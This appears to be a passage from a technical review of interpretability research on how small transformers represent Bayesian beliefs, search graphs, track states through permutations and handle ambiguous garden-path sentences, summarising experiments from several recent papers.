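The table uses the general formula in the paper's appendix. A simplified version in the main text normalizes the transition matrices differently, which makes every shift about 29% smaller and gives (0.343, 0.470, 0.187). The shifts have the same directions and fade at the same rate in both versions.

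The sum ranks the states correctly here but gives state 3 too little weight. Its errors grow when tokens agree, because it counts each token at full strength no matter how strongly the others already favor the same state. After two As, it gives state 1 a weight of 0.747, close to the Bayesian 0.735. As the run of As gets longer, that weight approaches 0.926, while the Bayesian belief levels off at 0.818. The sum can also produce weights that aren't valid probabilities. At the settings of the 2024 study, two As give state 1 a weight of 1.29 and each of the others −0.14.

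### What the attention head should look like

The formula's two parts correspond to the head's two circuits, so we can predict what each circuit does. The QK circuit should supply the fading, since that depends only on distance, and the OV circuit should supply the direction of the shift, since that depends only on the token.

Far enough into a sequence, attention weights that shrink by a factor of 0.55 per step and sum to one must be about 0.45 for the current position, 0.25 for the one before, 0.14 for the one before that, and so on. Since the current token should contribute its shift in full, the vector that the head copies from it must be about 1/0.45, or 2.2, times the shift. (This leaves aside any contribution from the token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer.)

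Piotrowski and colleagues found this arrangement in a model trained at $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Attention decayed with distance at about the predicted rate and barely depended on the tokens. The copied vectors formed three clusters, one per token, each pointing towards a different corner of the belief triangle.

The theory also predicts that a copied vector will be shorter where the next position attends to it more, since only the product of attention weight and vector matters. The second position attended to the first much more than later positions attended to their immediate predecessors, presumably because the second position can attend only to itself and the first. The vector copied from the first position was short, as predicted.

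Unlike an induction head, this head attends based only on distance, not content. But it too adds up the evidence afresh at every position, with each older token counting for a little less each time.

The MLP then corrects most of the difference between attention's sum and the Bayesian belief. In the example, it has to move (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) to about (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). Piotrowski and colleagues describe its effect as a smooth warping that stretches some regions of the triangle and compresses others, but they don't have a formula for it.

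### Why some processes need two heads

When $x$ is greater than 1/3, the eigenvalue $1 - 3x$ is negative. At $x = 0.5$, the process changes state at every step. An A one step ago suggests that the process was in state 1 then, and so is in a different state now. An A two steps ago slightly favours state 1, because the process may have left and come back. Going back from the current token, the weights are 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on.

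For the tokens A then B, with $\alpha$ still at 0.6, the corrections sum to about (0.067, 0.667, 0.267), and the full Bayesian belief is (0.111, 0.667, 0.222). State 1 is now the least likely of the three, whereas at $x = 0.15$ the same tokens made it the second most likely.

One head cannot produce this pattern, because its attention weights cannot be negative and it copies the same vector from a token to every position that attends to that token. If the head shifts the belief towards state 1 when A is two steps back, it must also do so when A is one step back. With two heads, one can attend at even distances and copy vectors that point towards the matching corner, while the other attends at odd distances and copies vectors that point the opposite way.

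The trained models behaved as this argument predicts. At $x = 0.5$, single-head models represented the belief triangle incompletely and made worse predictions. When Piotrowski and colleagues added a second head, the model learned the two complementary patterns, and its final activations closely matched the ideal beliefs. This is probably their best evidence for the mechanism, because the argument correctly predicts which models will fail and what change will fix them. Their other evidence is mainly matches between predicted and measured quantities, without interventions on individual activations.

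### How far the account extends

The sum of corrections closely matches the activations between attention and the MLP only when $\alpha$ is between about 0.2 and 0.6. Outside this range, the mismatch grows gradually, although the overall structure stays similar. The 2024 network had four layers and an $\alpha$ of 0.85, so it may not build its beliefs in the same way. Simplex, the organization where several of the researchers work, also describes the match as imperfect and says it has some leads on the deviations.

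Some details of the one-layer models remain unexplained. The embeddings at the first two positions point in the opposite direction to what the theory predicts. The formula also no longer matches the head in detail if the first layer has many heads.

Mess3 is an unusually easy case. Any sequence of its tokens is possible, whereas most sequences of English words are not. Its evidence also fades at a single rate. Other processes can have several eigenvalues, each with its own rate, and the theory requires a separate sum for each. Piotrowski and colleagues expect deeper models and interactions among heads to complicate the account further.

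*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that a somewhat larger transformer, with 2.68 million parameters, updated well as judged by its output. It was trained on HMM sequences of up to 20 tokens. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, differed from the exact Bayesian value by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to about 0.0125 bits for sequences of 30 tokens and 0.029 bits for 50.

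Errors grew smoothly beyond the training length, which counts against simple memorization. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the model had learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position, but a sum in which old evidence fades could also work on longer sequences, since distant tokens contribute almost nothing. Two different predictions can also have the same entropy, so the entropy measure doesn't show that the model favoured the right state.

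### Several independent questions at once

An observer is often uncertain about more than one thing. A reader may not know who is speaking or which year a story is set in, and the two answers may be unrelated. A network could keep one joint belief over all combinations of answers, or a separate belief for each question.

Five hidden processes with three states each have $3^5 = 243$ combinations of states. A joint belief over these combinations needs 242 dimensions, because the probabilities sum to one. Five separate beliefs need two dimensions each, or ten in total.

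In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which form transformers learn. They ran five processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token, so each of the 432 possible tokens stood for one combination of outputs. Nothing in the data marked this structure. Three of the processes were Mess3. The other two were Bloch Walk processes, which have no finite set of hidden states, but their predictive information also varies in two dimensions, so the totals of 10 and 242 still apply.

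The transformers learned to represent their beliefs about the five processes separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, while a joint representation would have needed about 135. The beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, so changing one had almost no effect on the others. This separation was already present in the token embeddings, before any attention. Models with a 480-dimensional residual stream also learned separate beliefs, even though they had ample room for a joint representation.

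Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information if each token updates each belief independently of the others. The processes can still influence one another, as long as that influence can be seen in the emitted tokens. The researchers also trained a transformer on a chain of processes, each dependent on the outputs of those before it, and its activations again settled into about ten dimensions.

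Accuracy drops when a token links the answers to different questions. As a simplified example, a message reports two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Half the time the message is genuine, and half the time it is chosen at random from the four possible messages. If it reads "1, 1", there is a 0.625 probability that both bits are 1 and a 0.125 probability for each of the other three combinations. Each bit taken separately has a 0.75 probability of being 1.

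If the observer then learns that the first bit is 0, the message must have been random, so the probability that the second bit is 1 goes back to 0.5. An observer who kept only a separate belief about each bit would leave it at 0.75, because those beliefs don't include the fact that both bits depend on the same message.

Shai and colleagues created this situation by replacing a fraction of the tokens with random ones. At every noise level, from 0.1% to 50%, the models first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly added dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. The researchers conclude that transformers have a bias towards separate beliefs, even when these make predictions worse. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less sharp preference.

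These results come from measuring and decoding activations. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) add an intervention in a related setting, where two simulated agents respond to each other's outputs. They trained transformers on the joint record of both agents and found in them a separate belief about each agent's hidden state. They replaced the belief about one agent with one from another sequence, and compared the model's prediction with the one Bayes' rule gives for the altered combination. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching the model's normal accuracy.

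Blending the old and new beliefs in different proportions produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the output depends on the probabilities and not just on which hypothesis is most likely. However, Ehrlich and colleagues could not steer every process they tried this way.

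## Can different positions work on different possibilities at the same time?

The transformers trained on hidden Markov models kept every hypothesis in one vector, as a set of weights on the possible hidden states. But a transformer could also work on different possibilities at different positions and combine the results through attention. Researchers have looked for this in two kinds of task, finding a route through a graph and working out where objects end up after a series of moves.

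### Searching a graph from every vertex

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a search task on directed acyclic graphs. Such a graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by one-way links, called edges, with no route that leads back to its starting point. The model received a list of edges in random order, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and had to output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal.

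Logical proofs have the same structure. Suppose we know that Alice is a mammal and want to prove that she can shiver. The rules are that mammals have fur, that anything with fur sheds, that mammals are warm-blooded, and that anything warm-blooded can shiver. "Alice has fur" and "Alice is warm-blooded" are both valid next steps, but only the second leads to the goal, and the model has to look further ahead to find this out. In a small graph, researchers can list every route and check the answer.

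Saparov and colleagues proposed that transformers learn to search a graph using an algorithm called path merging. The position of each vertex stores the set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, attention finds another position whose set connects with this one and copies that set over, so the position now holds both sets. A model that followed one branch to its end and went back if it failed could run out of layers before it found the goal in a single forward pass.

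Take a chain of nine vertices, 1 → 2 → 3 and so on up to 9. The first layer reads the edges, which gives position 1 the set {1, 2}, position 2 the set {2, 3}, and so on. From then on, position 1 reads from the furthest vertex in its own set:

| After layer | Position 1 has just read from | Set at position 1 | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | its own edge | 1 to 2 | 1 step |
| 2 | position 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 steps |
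| 3 | position 3 | 1 to 5 | 4 steps |
| 4 | position 5 | 1 to 9 | 8 steps |

Position 1 gains four vertices in the fourth layer because position 5 has already collected the vertices from 5 to 9. If position 1 had to follow the edges alone, one per layer, it would need eight layers to reach the end. (In the real input, a vertex can appear in several edges and therefore at several positions, which the example ignores.)

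The QK circuit has to select a useful position to read from, and the OV circuit has to copy the set of vertices stored there. Saparov and colleagues looked for two kinds of match, one where both positions' sets contain the same vertex, and one where the head uses position information to find a vertex one step beyond the current set. The algorithm can also run backwards, with each position storing the vertices that lead to it.

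Suppose the start has edges to B and C, and only B leads to the goal. The positions of B and C extend their sets in the same layers, and at the end only B's set contains the goal. The network can therefore check "the next step is B" and "the next step is C" at separate positions in one forward pass. Each set is also a kind of superposed state, since one vector represents several vertices. But the sets only record which vertices are reachable and don't assign a probability to any route. All the edges are in the input from the start, so the network computes what follows from them rather than revising a belief as new tokens arrive.

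### Evidence for path merging

To test this idea, Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer models with the GPT-2 architecture, one attention head per layer and a hidden size of 16. They removed the causal mask because the edges were listed in random order, and a vertex near the start of the list might need information from an edge near the end. The graphs had up to 41 vertices.

The model learned to search reliably only when its training data required it. In randomly generated graphs, finding the goal usually takes only one or two steps, and a model trained on 883 million such examples had low accuracy when it needed to look five steps ahead. The researchers then built a "balanced" set of graphs, in which the number of steps was spread evenly up to 20 and extra edges removed superficial cues to the answer. A model trained on these graphs was almost perfect on every test set, including the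 randomly generated graphs.

For each of 2,000 inputs, they set individual attention weights to zero or to a high value. They kept a link if the change lowered the score of the model's answer or disturbed another link they had kept. They then replaced vertices in the input with unused ones, and removed position information, to find out what each link depended on. Finally, they assembled the links into a diagram of how information travelled from input to output. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried information from every vertex on the correct path to the final position.

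By this measure, path merging explained almost all inputs in the trained models. The same analysis did not find the algorithm in an untrained network with random weights. This control was needed because the method searches so many attention links that it might find a suitable chain in any network.

The measure covers only the correct path, so it doesn't show whether positions on dead-end branches build up sets of their own, as they would in a parallel search of several routes. They probably do, because every position uses the same matrices and there is no obvious way to tell early on whether a vertex lies on the right path. Replacing the set stored for one branch and checking whether the model then chooses another would test this more directly. The analysis also discards attention links that fit neither merging nor copying from vertices reachable from the start or goal, and Saparov and colleagues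 accept that the models may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging.

The trained models also fell short of the doubling in the table. A merge is "maximal" if it combines the largest sets available in that layer, and the proportion of maximal merges was notably below 1. The task didn't require full doubling at every layer. With one layer to read the edges and five to merge them, a perfect version of the algorithm could reach 32 steps, but the longest search that fit into the input was 20. This may also be why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but nothing longer.

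### Working memory under a causal mask

Most large language models have a causal mask, so only positions late in the input can attend to enough of the graph for path merging.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a masked, decoder-only transformer with six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. The model read the edges of a tree with 16 vertices, followed by a goal and the root, and had to write out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

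The model works backwards from the goal. In the first layer, the head copies the source of each edge into the position of its target, much as a previous-token head does. A linear probe could then read the whole edge from the target's position with an F1 score of 1.00 (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1), up from 0.11 before that layer. At the source's position it scored only 0.19, as expected, because the causal mask prevents that position from attending to the target, which comes later.

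The final position also receives a copy of the goal. In each later layer, a "deduction head" finds the edge that ends at the most recently reached vertex and copies that edge's source. Unlike an induction head, which copies what comes after a match, it copies what comes before. If the tree contains A → B → C → goal, the final position collects C in the second layer, B in the third and A in the fourth. Since the first step happens in the second layer, a model with six layers can take five steps.

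Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between trees. If the head in layer 4 contributes only the vertex three steps above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same vertex in that position. They made such swaps for each head, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, these swaps in the last two layers made the model give confident wrong answers, so the heads in those layers must also do something else.

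Every vertex in a tree has only one parent, so a search that climbs from the goal has no rival routes to compare. When the path is longer than five steps, the model also copies other vertices into positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas or tokens it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. The deduction heads climb from these vertices and from the goal in the same layers. If the final position has found B → C → goal and a register has found A → E → B, a later layer can join the two paths at B and gain two steps at once.

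This is the same kind of merging that Saparov and colleagues described, but in a model that cannot attend to later positions. This model uses a few late positions as working memory instead of giving every vertex its own growing set. It starts these climbs before it has computed which ones lie on the path to the goal, so some stored subpaths may be irrelevant.

A probe recovered the subpaths from the registers after the fourth layer with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers had inferred the expected subpaths from the model's attention patterns, so the probe confirms that the registers contain what attention seems to copy into them. To test whether the model uses the subpaths, they replaced the register activations with ones from another tree. This had no effect on predictions for paths of up to four steps and very little for paths of five, but it clearly damaged predictions for longer paths,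 which the final position's own search doesn't fully cover.

Those predictions also depended on a heuristic in the model's last two layers, which find the children of the current vertex and raise the scores of those that have children of their own. This helps when the goal is still far away, because a vertex without children can be on the path only if it is the goal. The analysis covered only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training data had shuffled them. Preliminary observations suggested that the model uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with different tokens as registers.

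### Summarizing moves before the starting state is known

Merging also works for problems that seem to require going through a sequence in order. In a state-tracking problem, a model reads a series of changes and has to work out the resulting state, such as where a ball hidden under a cup ends up after someone shuffles the cups. Each move's effect on the ball depends on where the previous moves left it, so a position in the middle of the sequence seems unable to do anything useful until the earlier positions have finished.

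It can, however, work out what its own moves would do from every possible starting point. Suppose there are three cups and someone makes four swaps: left and middle, middle and right, left and right, then middle and right. One position can summarize the first two moves while another summarizes the last two:

| Ball starts under | After moves 1 and 2 | After moves 3 and 4 alone | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|
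| left | right | middle | left |
| middle | left | right | middle |
| right | middle | left | right |

The third column gives the ball's final position for all three places it could be before move 3 (left, middle, or right) at once. When the summary of the first two moves arrives, the network only has to look up the relevant result. A ball that starts on the left is on the right after two moves, and the third column shows that a ball on the right ends up back on the left. In this example, the four moves return every cup to its original place.

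Each column is a map from starting states to end states, and two maps combine into another map. The matrices in Bayesian updating can be grouped for the same reason. Those matrices contain probabilities, and a map is the special case in which every entry is 0 or 1. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes state tracking in general as composition in a finite monoid. A monoid is a set of updates with a rule for combining any two and one update that changes nothing. Finite monoids cover all the regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize.

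The map for a segment holds every hypothesis about its starting state, and none has to be more likely than the others. The room this takes depends on the problem. A map for a system with $n$ states has to list $n$ end states. Maps for shuffled cups take little room because each map is itself a rearrangement, so three cups have as many possible maps as arrangements, six of each.

### Which algorithm do trained models use?

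Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested this idea in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* They fine-tuned pretrained language models, mainly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after each rearrangement. The researchers also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes, some from scratch.

They compared several algorithms that a transformer could in principle use. It could apply one move per layer, in order. It could compute the answer in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three objects but is not thought to be possible for five. Or it could use what they call the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring segments in pairs. The position of the eighth move then covers moves 7 and 8 after one layer, moves 5 to 8 after two, and all eight after three. Each position needs information only from earlier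 moves, so the causal mask doesn't prevent this.

To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first move. They patched activations from one sequence into a run on the other, starting with the first position and gradually adding later ones. At each layer, they measured how many positions they had to replace before the model gave the answer for the sequence the activations came from.

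With the associative algorithm, information about the first move has reached position 2 after one layer, and position 8 will later collect it by way of position 4. The replacement therefore has to include position 2 after the first layer, position 4 after the second and position 8 after the third. For a sequence of eight moves, the two step-by-step schemes predict:

| Algorithm | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
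|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The same numbers also give the count of positions where a probe should be able to read the correct arrangement. With an algorithm that uses a fixed number of layers, this count would jump from 1 to 8 at one layer.

Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern in both patching and probing, and found no evidence for the other two algorithms. In the models that followed this pattern most closely, the strongest attention links formed a rough tree, with later layers reading from more widely spaced positions.

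Other models used a variant that first narrows down the answer. Any rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps. This property, called parity, depends only on how many odd moves there have been, not on their order, so the model can compute it in a few layers by attending to the odd moves. In one such model trained on three objects, the most specialized head attended significantly more to odd moves than to even ones at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested. The highest figure in a model without the parity shortcut was about 3%. Parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the model finds the right one among the rest by combining segments as before.

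After about two layers, a probe on these models gave the correct arrangement of three objects a probability of about 1/3. This doesn't show that the model was holding three candidates open, because a probe would give the same result if the activations contained only parity, which three of the six arrangements share. In the patching experiments, replacing the early positions at intermediate layers led to predictions with the wrong parity, as expected if the model had already passed parity on to the final position and was still working out the rest. Parity and the rest of the answer therefore take separate routes through the network.

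The order of the training data alone could determine which variant a model learned. GPT-2 models were about evenly split, whereas Pythia models tended to learn the purely associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity variant if not. Training a model to predict parity first made it more likely to learn the parity variant. Models of both types were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, but those without the parity shortcut generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than those with it.

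Li and colleagues stress that the algorithms require these patterns, but that finding the patterns does not prove a model uses the algorithms. Patching shows how far information about the first move has travelled. It does not directly show that the position of the eighth move holds a complete map of moves 5 to 8, covering every possible starting arrangement. To establish that, researchers would have to read the map out, change it, and check that the final answer changes correctly for different starting arrangements.

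It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond shuffling. Li and colleagues report preliminary evidence that models use the same algorithms when given the moves as instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3". They leave open whether models also use these algorithms to track situations described in ordinary language.

### How many layers does it take?

If each layer can double the length of a segment, a sequence of $k$ steps needs about $\log_2 k$ layers, plus a few to prepare the input and produce the answer. Not counting those few, that is 7 layers for 100 steps, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million. This assumes that a vector can hold the map or set it has to store, and that attention can pick out one position precisely among many. A network of fixed depth can still only handle sequences up to a certain length, but each additional layer can double that length.

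Whether fewer layers would be enough depends on the problem. For three objects, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length, because the model only has to track parity and a count modulo three. The trained models nevertheless used an algorithm whose depth grows with sequence length, so training does not necessarily find the shallowest solution.

With five or more objects, there is probably no such shortcut. In circuit theory, circuits of fixed depth can solve the problems in the class TC⁰, but as far as anyone knows, some problems in the class NC¹ require a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be converted into the problem of tracking five objects,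 which is itself in NC¹. If NC¹ contains any problem that TC⁰ does not, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved, then no fixed number of layers can track five objects through sequences of every length.

This argument does not rule out a number of layers that grows more slowly than the logarithm. Sanford and colleagues found a stronger result for deciding whether two vertices in a graph are connected, which is that logarithmic depth is both sufficient and necessary. The claim that it is necessary depends on the conjecture that parallel computers cannot quickly tell one long loop from two shorter ones if each machine has little memory. It also assumes that the network's vectors are small compared with the length of the input, since a wide enough network could gather the whole graph at one position and would not need logarithmic depth.

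These limits apply to a single forward pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps gets another pass for each token, so it can search or count one step at a time.

### Can training find these algorithms?

A network with enough layers for path merging may still fail to learn it. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size. After 236 million examples, the share of models that had reached 99.5% training accuracy fell towards zero as the graphs grew.

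Adding parameters did not help when the researchers trained models of widely varying sizes on graphs of up to 31 vertices. Larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relationship to how much more training was needed to reach a solution. Decoder-only models with the kind of position encoding common in current language models had the same difficulty, so the missing causal mask was not the cause. The artificial notation was not the cause either, since models trained on sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" behaved similarly.

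Saparov and colleagues also let the models write out their search. In one version, the models learned depth-first search, which follows one branch and backtracks at a dead end. In the other, they repeatedly chose a visited vertex and then one of its unvisited neighbours. This made each step easier, and three or four layers were enough, but the models still struggled more as the graphs grew. In depth-first search, larger models needed fewer examples, but each example took more computation, which cancelled the advantage.

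All these models were small and started from random weights, so they are weak evidence about large pretrained models. Saparov and colleagues say that much larger models might still acquire the ability, and that a training curriculum or a design that reuses its layers might help. But their models had enough layers for the graphs they failed to learn, so a lack of layers is not the only obstacle.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi approach the question mathematically, first showing why one layer of attention is not enough for depth-first search. For a dense graph with $N$ vertices, the number of heads times the width of the vectors times their numerical precision would have to grow at least as fast as $N^2$. With two layers, this product only has to grow as $N \log N$. As with an induction head, the first layer marks each token with the previous token,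 so the second layer can match the source of an edge and copy its target.

The second layer in their design has two heads. One raises the scores of all the current vertex's neighbours and cancels the scores of those already visited. The other gives a smaller score to the vertex that the search came from. The model therefore has both options at every step, but it goes back only when there are no unvisited neighbours. If several neighbours are still unvisited, they all keep a high score until the model writes down its choice.

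Ma and Sojoudi prove that an idealized form of gradient descent, in which the weights change continuously, can learn this arrangement. In their experiments on 300 random graphs with 16 vertices, the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 search states they tested. The score for going forward grew about twice as fast as the score for going back, which kept the two options in the right order.

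However, the proof assumes a setup in which training has relatively little to learn. The first layer and what the second layer's heads copy are fixed in advance. Only the matrices that determine where those heads attend can change, and they start from specially chosen values. Attention in the second layer uses the raw scores instead of a softmax. All the training examples come from a single graph with its vertices relabelled, and the width of the vectors grows with the number of vertices. These conditions may explain why the result is so much more favourable than the one Saparov and colleagues obtained when they trained whole networks on depth-first search.

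The algorithm that Ma and Sojoudi prove a transformer can learn is also sequential, since the model writes down one vertex at a time. (They cite a separate proof about learning to search with continuous thoughts, which are output vectors that a model feeds back to itself without turning them into words.) For parallel search, they show only that suitable weights exist. With $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, a transformer without a causal mask can check whether a branch leads to the goal within

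$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps of the current vertex. Six layers can look 9 steps ahead, and ten layers can look 129. The first two layers set up the edges and the last makes the choice, while each layer in between doubles the distance, as in path merging. Knowing that a goal is within range does not guarantee the shortest route, and Ma and Sojoudi do not show that training would find these weights.

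## Do language models keep several readings of an ambiguous sentence?

In the graph and shuffling tasks, researchers wrote the rules, so they could list every hypothesis in advance. Ordinary sentences rarely allow this, but some come close. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue in two ways. If the bill is what the politician signed, a comma should come next. If "signed" has no object, "the bill" begins the main clause, and the next word could be "was". Most readers assume the politician signed the bill and stumble when they reach "was". Linguists call sentences like this garden path sentences, because the opening leads readers towards an interpretation they later have to abandon.

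Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have argued for decades about what readers do with such an opening. In serial accounts, a reader builds one parse (an analysis of the grammatical structure) and replaces it if it fails, while in parallel accounts, a reader keeps several and shifts weight among them. The same question applies to language models. Each sentence allows two hypotheses until a later word rules one out, and researchers can look inside the model before and after that word.

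### What predictions alone can show

Suppose a reader gives the first reading a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and that "was" has a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Its overall probability is then

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0209$$

Almost all of the probability of "was" comes from the second, less likely reading. Psycholinguists usually express such probabilities as surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. The surprisal of "was" is 5.6 bits, compared with 10 bits for a reader who had dropped the second reading. After "was", the probability of the second reading rises from 0.1 to 0.96 by Bayes' rule.

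Language models find "was" in sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset" less surprising than people seem to, which might suggest that the models have kept both readings of "The girl fed the lamb". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) discusses reading times that Huang and colleagues collected from 2,000 people. In such sentences, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than in versions like "The girl who was fed the lamb was upset". GPT-2 found the same words about 4 bits more surprising. Each bit adds roughly 2 milliseconds of reading time in ordinary sentences, so this predicts a slowdown of only about 8 milliseconds.

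Timkey and his co-authors tested whether the gap arises because language models hold more parses at once than people do. They used recurrent neural network grammars, which are not transformers but build explicit parses, and let them keep between 1 and 1,000 parses. The predicted slowdown was largest when the models kept about 2 to 10. With only one, the parses were so poor that the ambiguous and unambiguous versions were about equally surprising. The predicted slowdown was far too small at every setting, even when the researchers removed every parse with the correct reading.

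Low surprisal at "was" is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept the second reading, because a parser without that reading can also give "was" too much probability. The result is also evidence against the idea that human difficulty depends only on how many parses people can hold. Timkey and colleagues suggest that people also use a separate process to reanalyse a sentence when their first parse fails.

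Another way to estimate how much probability a model gives each reading is to sample many completions of the sentence. Aina and Linzen, in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021), parsed the completions and used the share that fit each reading as the estimate. This shows how the model's output divides between the readings, but not whether the model represented either one before it began to write.

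### Reading the parse from the activations

In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) looked for the readings inside GPT-2. They first used a probe that maps word vectors into a space where the distance between two words approximates the number of grammatical links between them. The parse is the shortest set of links that connects all the words. For "Even though the band left the party", the probe linked "party" to "left", as if the band had left a party. That link disappeared when the next word was "went", even though the causal mask kept the vectors for "left" and "party" unchanged.

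The parse changed because the new vector for "went" lay between those for "left" and "party". Suppose "left" and "party" are 1.4 apart, and "went" is 1.0 from each. The shortest tree connecting all three words now runs through "went", so the direct link between "left" and "party" is no longer part of the tree. A later word can change the parse this way without changing anything at earlier positions. This is a hypothesis about how the model revises its parse, since the tree comes from the probe and the model may never compute it.

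A single tree cannot represent two readings, so the researchers also trained probes that give probabilities. These probes follow a parser that, at each step, either links two words in a chosen direction or moves on to the next word. The design that worked best applied a small neural network to the vectors of the two words the parser was considering.

To test whether GPT-2 uses the information this probe detects, Eisape and colleagues adjusted the model's activations in small steps that each raised the probability the probe assigned to one reading. In layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, shifting towards the reading in which the party "went on" made matching continuations about eight times as likely. (The paper equates this with 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of about 20.) Edits based on the other two probe designs did not have the expected effect, and the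 paper describes even the successful effects as small in absolute terms. The experiment is evidence that the model uses information about the parse, but it does not show that both parses were present together.

### Features for each reading

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, asked directly whether models represent one reading or several. They studied Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2b, which has over 2 billion. They used 24 sentences of each of three types:

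| Opening | First reading, and what follows | Other reading, and what follows |
|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | The politician signed the bill: "," | The bill begins the main clause: "was" |
| The guitarist knew the song | The guitarist knew the song: "." | The song begins a new clause: "was" |
| The woman brought the mail | The woman brought the mail: "." | Someone brought the woman the mail: "was" |

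They first checked that the models' predictions responded to grammar. Replacing "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, made the comma more likely and "was" less likely. Replacing it with "arrived", which cannot take an object, had the opposite effect. With the ambiguous verbs, both models gave the comma a higher probability than "was" after "signed the bill", but a lower one after "knew the song". The researchers left the third type out of their main analyses because both continuations had low probabilities.

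They then broke the models' activations into sparse autoencoder features and estimated how much removing each one would change the difference in probability between the two continuations. In Pythia, they found 65 influential features for the "signed the bill" sentences and 155 for the "knew the song" sentences, and labelled them by hand. Most features in the lower layers responded to a single word, such as "the". Some in the higher layers responded to grammatical roles, such as subjects, objects or words that could end a subordinate clause.

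These roles distinguish the two readings, because "the bill" is the object of "signed" in one and the subject of the main clause in the other. To test whether Pythia relies on these features, Hanna and Mueller set the subject detectors to 2.0 and the object detectors to 0 at "bill". They also changed the features that mark the end of the clause, moving it from "bill" to "signed". Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. The opposite change in the "knew the song" sentences made the full stop the more likely continuation. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect.

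The researchers had found the features in only 24 sentences of each type, but the interventions had the same effect on Pythia when repeated on about 7,950 of each. The interventions also reversed Gemma's preferences. But in Gemma's "knew the song" sentences, the probability of a full stop rose only to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to about one in a billion. Some other continuation was probably more likely than either.

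### Are both readings present in the same sentence?

On the ambiguous sentences, the Pythia features for each reading had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of each set were active. Since such features are inactive on almost all inputs, Hanna and Mueller concluded that the model represents both readings at once.

Because of the averaging trap, the average activations alone do not establish this. The share of active features is better evidence. If no sentence activated both kinds of feature, each sentence would contribute to only one of the two average shares, so they could not add up to more than 100%. Both shares exceeded 50%, so at least some sentences must have activated both kinds, assuming that each share is an average over sentences. There may have been few of them. If both shares were 55%, 10% of the sentences could account for the excess.

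Features for both readings can also be active together without the model treating both as possible. For example, a feature that detects direct objects might respond weakly to most nouns after a verb, even where the grammar rules out an object. One check is to measure each reading's features in sentences that allow only the other reading.

Hanna and Mueller made this comparison with parse probes based on the best design from Eisape and colleagues. On the ambiguous sentences, the probes gave moderate probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. But on sentences that allowed only one reading, they usually gave some probability to the impossible reading too. Some of the probability on both readings must therefore come from the probes' imprecision. In layers 3 and 4, the probes also relied on about 35–45% of the same features as the model's preference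 between the continuations, so they are not fully independent evidence.

The list of features is also far from complete. Hanna and Mueller measured this with faithfulness, which compares the effect of the selected features with that of the whole model:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{selected features}) - m(\text{no features})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{no features})}$$

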